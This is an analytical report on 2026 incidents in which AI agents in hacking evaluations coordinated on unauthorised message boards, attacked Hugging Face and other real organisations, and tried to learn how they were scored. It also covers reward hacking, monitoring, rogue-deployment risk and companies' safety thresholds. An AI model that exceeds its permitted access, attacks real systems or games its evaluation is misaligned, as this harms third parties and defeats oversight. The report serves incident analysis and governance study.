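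Severity matters because a manager who saw only a weekly total of cases would have missed the rise in serious ones. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

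The delay may also have made the behaviour worse through OpenAI's own training. In July, agents rebuilt the message board. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board and the internet were open to them. Training reinforces whatever earns a good score, so if a loophole stays open during training, agents can learn to use it habitually.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the test continue

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and reaching further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

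The staff had noticed the activity and correctly identified its source, but they misjudged what it meant and what to do about it. OpenAI has not published their reasons. One innocent explanation is that responders expected signs of hacking, because ExploitGym asks models to hack. Once they had traced the alert to a known test, they may have thought it was resolved, although this did not show that the activity was harmless. They may also not have known how far it had gone. Agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal service the day before, but by OpenAI's account, its responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

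OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have required a pause if somebody had given it the highest severity. Such a rule makes sense when a needless pause does little harm. If a pause loses one day of testing and a breach does as much damage as losing 100 days, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1%.

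A default also helps when few people are around to consult. 27 June was a Saturday, and the alerts on 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays. Nothing published shows that the timing affected the decisions, but agents keep running through weekends, when senior staff are often off work.

### 5 to 7 July: the repair and the restart

The agents used the internal service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, incident responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

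The technical repair was quick and competent, but it did not address why the agents had looked for a weakness or what would stop them from finding another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges that the company did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and they set up a new board on 8 July.

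This was probably the best opportunity to prevent the attack. Senior people were paying attention and the tests had already stopped, so caution only required waiting longer. The on-call staff had known about the message board for eight days. If someone outside the team running a halted test had been required to review every earlier alert about it before it could restart, the people deciding on the restart would have learned of the 27 June findings, though they might still have drawn the wrong conclusion. OpenAI says it is now making clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

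### 11 to 21 July: finding out who did it

The break-in began on 11 July. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

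Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to learn of its agents' role. The discovery was partly luck. On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. Without that second intrusion, OpenAI might have stayed unaware for longer, although Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up an OpenAI address.

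Even on 19 July, the response was slower than the new rule would require. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was a victim, but not whether its own agents could be responsible. Asking the second question could have saved two or three days, because OpenAI's records would have shown its agents contacting Hugging Face since May. A company that runs hacking tests could require staff to search such records whenever a service its agents have contacted reports a break-in.

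### The size of the attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR looked separately at 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

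The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a general method for producing the correct answers, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI found some that declined to take part for that reason.

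METR's findings are about the agents. The agreed scope left out how OpenAI's staff responded, so the account of who knew what, and when, relies on OpenAI's own statements.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI partly blames missing safeguards. In later experiments, its standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if a company launches 20,000 agents and one in 20 would otherwise attempt an attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten that would, and a single agent can start a message board. Safeguards that block hacking also prevent a test from measuring hacking ability.

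Monitoring doesn't have this drawback, because watching a model doesn't have to change its result. OpenAI already had software that checks models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working, but did not use it on this evaluation. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Staff did receive an alert two weeks before the break-in, but they let the test continue.

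OpenAI's second explanation is that training rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. The company found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

Impossible tasks added to the pressure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The benchmark's creators had already suggested that some tasks might have no solution, so OpenAI could have removed the doubtful ones or rewarded agents for saying they were stuck. It is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

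OpenAI's third explanation is that responsibility for incidents was spread too widely. Strange behaviour by agents did not fit neatly into either safety or security, and responding to it required several specialist teams. The company is less consistent about how much it blames its own staff. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it writes that they "should" have.

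### An ordinary failure or a new kind of incident

To a security engineer, much of this could look like an ordinary operational failure. Staff explained an alert without resolving it, one team's knowledge did not reach another, and a service went back into use before anyone understood the whole problem. The same mistakes also help human intruders. OpenAI's remedies include long-established security practices, such as giving each program only the access it needs and never relying on a single barrier. On this view, the company needed better security discipline more than a new theory of AI behaviour.

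METR describes the incident's scale and complexity as "unprecedented", and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had followed AI risk closely for years, but the attack still surprised her. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

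The two views mostly concern different parts of the story. The operational view explains the decisions in May, June and early July well, since what staff could see then was much smaller than what followed, but it doesn't explain why the consequences were so severe. A few human intruders might have taken weeks to find and combine the weaknesses that hundreds of agents, sharing each discovery, exploited in days. Ordinary carelessness is more dangerous when so little time passes between a missed alert and serious harm.

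### Did small violations become normal?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation of why capable people disregard warnings. She studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, and the engineers and their managers came to accept more and more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that their idea of what was normal had shifted, and that they had not knowingly broken the rules.

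This could explain OpenAI's inaction only if the same people saw repeated violations, found reasons to accept them and became more tolerant as a result. Some evidence fits this explanation. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI also describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way the developer did not intend, as a common problem in training. Responders used to agents taking shortcuts might have seen the activity of 27 June as another example.

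Other evidence does not fit this explanation. When responders found the compromised service on 5 July, they treated it as serious and acted the same day. The leaders in charge did not know the message board existed, so they could not have grown used to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure, and restored limited access only after adding safeguards.

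Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits the published record better. It means that an organisation's division into teams and levels can keep important information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. One team saw the board in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders handling the July incident saw a damaged server.

There is too little evidence to rule out normalisation among the on-call staff. It would help to know what they wrote on 27 June, whether they had seen similar activity before, and how many such alerts they had closed without harm. It is also unclear whether the researchers who spoke to METR knew about the boards in May or reconstructed the history afterwards. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

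### Similar incidents elsewhere

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged open internet access for agents an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July in which agents had internet access by design. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no resulting harm.

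One difference from *Challenger* is that AISI's old decision stayed in force while the models became more capable; its tolerance for risk did not loosen. Making such decisions expire with each new generation of models, so that someone has to approve them again, would address this problem directly.

Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an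 outside testing company. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real.

Meta's case also involved the testing company Irregular. Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, compromised a real organisation. According to Fortune (2026), Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

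These disclosures came close together partly because one company's announcement led others to search, so their timing is weak evidence of whether such incidents were becoming more common. After the first two, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's and AISI's cases strengthen the evidence for a pattern, but less than two fully independent cases would, because Meta and Anthropic used the same testing company and Claude Mythos 5 was involved at both Anthropic and AISI.

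Some evidence of a wider problem was public before the July attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR published that report on 19 May, about a week before OpenAI's internal team saw the message board. Someone who knew of both would have had good reason to take the board seriously. Anthropic's April cases would have been further evidence, but Anthropic had not found them yet.

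It is harder to tell whether such behaviour was becoming more frequent. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500 and AISI found unauthorised actions in one in 12, but they used different tests, gave the models different access and counted different things. Neither has published monthly rates. Of the three models in Anthropic's cases, only the newest stopped after concluding that its target was real. This could mean that behaviour is improving, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases. To find a trend, developers would need to run the same test on successive models with the same monitoring, and record every violation and its severity.

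## How warning thresholds turn a measurement into a decision

On a Saturday in June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge on the spot whether an alert was serious enough to stop a test. A warning threshold lets people do most of that thinking beforehand. The developer names a level, explains how it will measure whether a model or a trend has reached it, and promises to act when it has. Staff then only have to compare each new reading with that level.

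A warning threshold works if it is easy to compare a measurement with it. If the threshold is vague, someone still has to interpret it under pressure, and an imprecise measurement may not show whether it has been crossed. The promised action may also be so slight that crossing the threshold changes little. In 2026, Anthropic had each of these problems to some degree with its threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

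### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, does not seem close to this. The dispute is about the second condition, which is that Anthropic sees "dramatic acceleration".

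Dramatic acceleration has two conditions, one about pace and one about cause. On pace, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without such help. On cause, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

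Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate fits two such years of growth into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. That is three triplings instead of one, which matches the upper end of Cotra's estimate of how much faster methods must improve.

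The words "expect" and "plausible" make the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic need not wait for proof. The word "fastest" makes it harder, because it sets a higher baseline than an average would. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before is similar to the policy's measure, but its baseline is the average from March 2024 to October 2025. It compares roughly 29 index points a year now with 15 then. If Anthropic's models had once gained 17 points a year over three generations without much help from AI, the factor that matters for the policy would be 29/17, or 1.7.

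In the July version, Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold by only keeping progress steady. Suppose ideas become so much harder to find that the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but with AI it stays the same. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but this doesn't count because the trend could continue without progress speeding up. Anthropic added that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has been difficult to define.

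### What Anthropic promised to do

For each threshold, Anthropic distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives both for automated research.

| Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|
| Carry out unusually ambitious research projects on security | Make a strong case that even state-backed groups cannot use or steal models to cause a catastrophe |
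| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff and AI systems | Make a strong case that even insiders, up to the chief executive, cannot do so |
| Test models systematically for misalignment, and find ways round its own safeguards better than outside testers can | Make a strong case that models have no dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence |
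| Publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer | |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column on its own. It promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past this threshold and clearly no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

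The policy was firmer before February 2026. Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change, pointing out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore weaker than many people thought. Even so, reaching a threshold could once have stopped training, and now it mainly leads to more security work, monitoring and reporting.

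Some of those duties also depend on whether a particular model, rather than the trend, has crossed the threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But acceleration is a property of a series of models, so Anthropic could conclude that the series has met the threshold when no existing model has. It is unclear whether the duty would apply yet in that case.

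### From "not yet" to "met"

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the definition of the threshold |
| 15 July | Date as of which the August risk report assesses Anthropic's models |
| August | Anthropic reports that acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report |
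| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, because of models it expects |

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new definition among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic had therefore changed the test a week before the date on which it assessed itself. The change probably had little effect on the result, because the new definition excludes steady progress and Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

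In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that the company was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, a more powerful internal model, but was not slowing development broadly.

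Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still wrote that a true factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

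METR was right about the wording. A factor of 1.3 is also less than 2, so someone who read only the public version could not have known that Anthropic was within a few per cent of its own threshold. METR disagreed less with the conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

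Cotra went further the day after METR published, but she was judging Anthropic's position in the autumn, when it had newer models. By then METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic asks only that AI's role be plausible, so her reading of the cause condition is hard to dispute. The pace condition is more doubtful, because METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 and the policy's baseline may be stricter than METR's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the responsible scaling officer who oversees the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

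Anthropic announced its next judgements in a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. These last two statements are compatible because the one about Mythos 5.2 covers only that model, while the prospectus describes the direction of the company's research.

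Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them will always respond late. Basing decisions on expected models lets it respond sooner. On 15 July, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. By 10 November, 118 days later, a time horizon that doubles every 129 days would have grown by a factor of 1.9.

The drawback is that forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it expected, how much acceleration they would bring, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

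Concealment is too simple an explanation for these months. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it had no duty to disclose (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The November announcement may also have served the company's interest, since an honest account of the risks may reassure investors, and some will see rapid progress as a reason to buy.

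### Whether 1.9 is less than 2

METR's main measurement gives a central estimate of 1.9 for the factor, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true factor could be above or below 2. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the factor had been 1.2 or 3. The probability that the true factor exceeds 2 depends on the shape of the distribution assumed for the uncertainty.

A lognormal distribution is a common choice for ratios. It treats the logarithm of the factor as following a bell curve, so a result twice as high as the centre is as likely as one half as high. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

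*σ* = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.624 / 3.92 ≈ 0.159.

If the curve is centred on METR's estimate, the threshold lies (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations above the centre. About 37% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, which is the chance that the factor exceeds 2.

However, the upper end of the published interval is 1.47 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 1.27 times the lower end, so no lognormal curve fits all three numbers. Centring the curve instead on the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean √(1.5 × 2.8) ≈ 2.05, puts the threshold slightly below the centre and raises the probability to 56%. Two analysts using the same published figures could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

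Both calculations assume that the interval covers all the uncertainty, but it covers only the error in each model's score. If the true uncertainty is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, the two probabilities become 44% and 53%, both closer to 50% than before.

More data would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. To be 95% sure that a factor estimated at 1.9 is below 2, METR would need to cut the standard deviation to about a fifth of its current size. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent measurements, that would take about 26 times as much data. No developer trains enough models to supply that much before the trend changes, so a company that waits for statistical certainty near its threshold has in effect decided not to act.

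### Acting on a 37% chance

People can decide sensibly without knowing which side of the line they are on. They need to compare the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the threshold has been crossed, *C* the cost of a false alarm, which means responding when it has not, and *L* the extra cost of a miss, which means failing to respond when it has. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Responding is the cheaper choice when

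*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Respond if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% |
| The same | 50% |
| 1.7 times as much | 37% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 1% |

At 37%, it makes sense to respond if a miss would be more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At 56%, it makes sense if a miss would be more than 0.8 times as bad. The choice of curve therefore matters only to someone who thinks the two mistakes are about equally bad. Anyone who thinks a missed acceleration would be several times worse than a needless response should respond with either curve.

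Whether a 37% chance justifies acting also depends on the response. It is more than enough for Anthropic to log its AI development more thoroughly and invite an outside reviewer, because a false alarm would waste only some money and staff time, and much of the work would be useful anyway. Stopping development is far more expensive, and it could increase the danger if a less careful competitor took the lead. Someone who thinks a needless pause would do more than 0.6 times as much harm as a missed acceleration should not pause at 37%. A single threshold at a factor of 2 is therefore a poor way to trigger both responses. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the same measures.

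The threshold depends on whose losses are counted, because the company bears the loss from most false alarms while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Suppose a miss would do society ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and the company would bear all the loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a miss. Society should want a response at any probability above 9%, but the company, counting only its own losses, would wait until 50%. At 37%, honest managers who calculated correctly for their company would wait when society should want them to respond.

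The calculation assumes a single choice between responding and waiting, but a company can respond partly, gather evidence and decide again in a month. Waiting makes more sense if a decisive result is about to arrive than if the next month's evidence will be as ambiguous as the last. Nobody can estimate *L* reliably either. The calculation is still useful because it helps people who disagree about a pause find out whether they disagree about the probability or about how bad the consequences would be.

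### Who decides, and how freely

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what should follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report in advance only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks. The responsible scaling officer also decides what the policy means. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

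OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. Companies revise these documents often, and OpenAI has since described its requirements as stricter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration that counts | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI use makes progress substantially faster than it was historically |
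| Response | More security, monitoring and testing; reviewed risk reports | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security; a reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Final decision | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
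| Room for exceptions | Promises to delay only in two competitive situations | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Adoption may depend on whether other companies do the same |

OpenAI combined the highest threshold with the strongest response. Its threshold, a fivefold acceleration, is far above anything METR measured at Anthropic, so a company could double its pace without coming near it. OpenAI's framework also has a lower level for research automation, which calls for better security, and a second way to reach the top level, through an AI that outperforms human research scientists. Anthropic set an earlier threshold but committed to less. Neither policy is plainly stricter, because a company can promise a severe response but set the threshold so high that the response is unlikely to be triggered.

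Google DeepMind kept the most discretion over the level of its threshold, because it did not define "substantially" with a number. When it reported no significant acceleration in October, outsiders could question its data but had no published figure to check that conclusion against. OpenAI gave its board explicit power to reverse the executives' decision. In all three companies, people who answer to the company decide whether it has crossed its own threshold.

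### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal standards can still stop a product's release. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

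OpenAI gave up a release it had planned, which is better evidence that its standards matter than any wording in a framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But the setback was limited, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. The decision shows that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks, but not whether it would accept one of a year.

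A release standard also has an advantage over a threshold on acceleration, because a model stays unreleased unless somebody approves it on a known date before launch. Research continues by default, with no launch date to force a decision about its pace, so acceleration continues while a decision is delayed. Under Anthropic's plan for Model 2, for example, the company could keep the model from the public while continuing its research.

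Companies could copy this feature of release standards. A developer might require large-scale automated research to stop on a set date each quarter unless the responsible people sign a statement that the acceleration is below the threshold, including how likely they think this is and why. Indecision would then delay the company's research instead of adding to the risk for everyone else.

### Vague lines and precise ones

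Critics of vague thresholds object that the party with the most to lose gets to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Words such as "plausible" and "substantially attributable" allowed well-informed people to reach opposite conclusions from largely the same evidence, and only Anthropic's conclusion had any effect. This matters even if the company was honest, because staff who want the research to continue may sincerely find the evidence for a factor of 1.9 slightly more convincing than the evidence for 2.1.

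Precise thresholds have a poor record too. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in October 2024, saying that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also replaced a threshold for AI systems that can copy and maintain themselves with a checkpoint for further evaluation, because it decided that the original level did not warrant the safeguards attached. A threshold based on METR's time horizon would have done just as badly. A company that had promised in January 2026 to act when a model reached 30 hours would have found by May that nobody could measure 30 hours reliably.

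A precise number also encourages companies to game the measurement, which they can do without slowing their research. METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions about task difficulty, so a company that had promised to act at 2, but had not specified the method in advance, could choose a defensible calculation that gave a lower number. It could also train its models less on the benchmarks in the index, or add benchmarks on which they improve slowly.

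Anthropic has rewritten its acceleration threshold three times in 2026, in February, April and July. It said the April change clarified the phrase about compressing two years of progress into one, which readers had found unclear, and did not significantly alter the policy. Some revision is a sign that people are learning, and a company would be no safer for keeping a definition it knew to be wrong. But a company that can revise its threshold can also move it when it is close to crossing it. Anthropic publishes each new version and records the differences, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

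A vague procedure does more harm than a vague description of the danger. Nobody can specify years ahead what a dangerous acceleration will look like, but a developer can state three months ahead which models it will count, which baseline it will use, how it will treat task difficulty and at what probability it will respond. It could then revise the method only for later periods, so that it could not change how it calculated a result after seeing that it was just above the threshold. Rules set this way in July would have determined whether 1.97 required a response in August.

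Stating the threshold as a probability would not remove the company's stake in the result, because the company would still choose the probability and do the calculation. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In November, METR could say that 1.97 was roughly 2, but only Anthropic could decide that the threshold had been met.

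## What outside evaluators can see and what they must take on trust

METR could object to Anthropic's figure of "less than 2" only because Anthropic had let it read the private version of the risk report. External evaluators mostly work inside frontier developers by invitation, and its terms determine what they learn and what they may publish. Those terms differed widely across METR's three largest engagements of 2026.

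In May, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. In August, it published a joint investigation with Redwood Research into the agents that attacked Hugging Face. From August to October, it assessed research acceleration at Anthropic.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic assessment |
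|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A METR team, including one researcher placed inside Anthropic | Two people from METR, one from Redwood Research | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Time | Several months | Six days on OpenAI's premises | Eleven weeks |
| Material seen | Best internal models; answers to a questionnaire; incidents the companies reported privately | About 1,300 agent transcripts; over 70,000 messages and files | Scores of unreleased models; data on training and staff; forecasts; about 15 interviews |
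| Material not seen | Open-ended accounts of how the companies train models | The model behind most of the attack; nearly everything outside the agreed dates | The unreleased models themselves, which METR did not ask to use |
| Scope | METR wrote the questions, but each needed an obvious link to misalignment | OpenAI set the dates; its own response was off limits | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could decline requests |
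| Redaction | Each company, at its discretion | OpenAI, except for the basic terms of the engagement | Anthropic, for any non-public information |
| Payment | No fee | No fee; about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | No fee; free use of Anthropic's models |

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August. METR depends on AI companies mostly for access. In the Hugging Face report, it acknowledged that criticism might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this concern had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

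*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, which might disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR discloses these ties. According to Bot Mutiny, it also disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

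### How the limits affected the findings

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

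Part of this conclusion depends on what the companies told METR. Monitoring works better if models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks than if they can reason at length in numbers that people cannot read. All four companies said their models did not have designs that allowed this unreadable reasoning. METR could test this indirectly by measuring how well models did without written reasoning, since a model with a hidden way to reason should still do well. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the written reasoning to look legible. That is harder to test, because reasoning trained to look legible could read the same as reasoning that is naturally clear.

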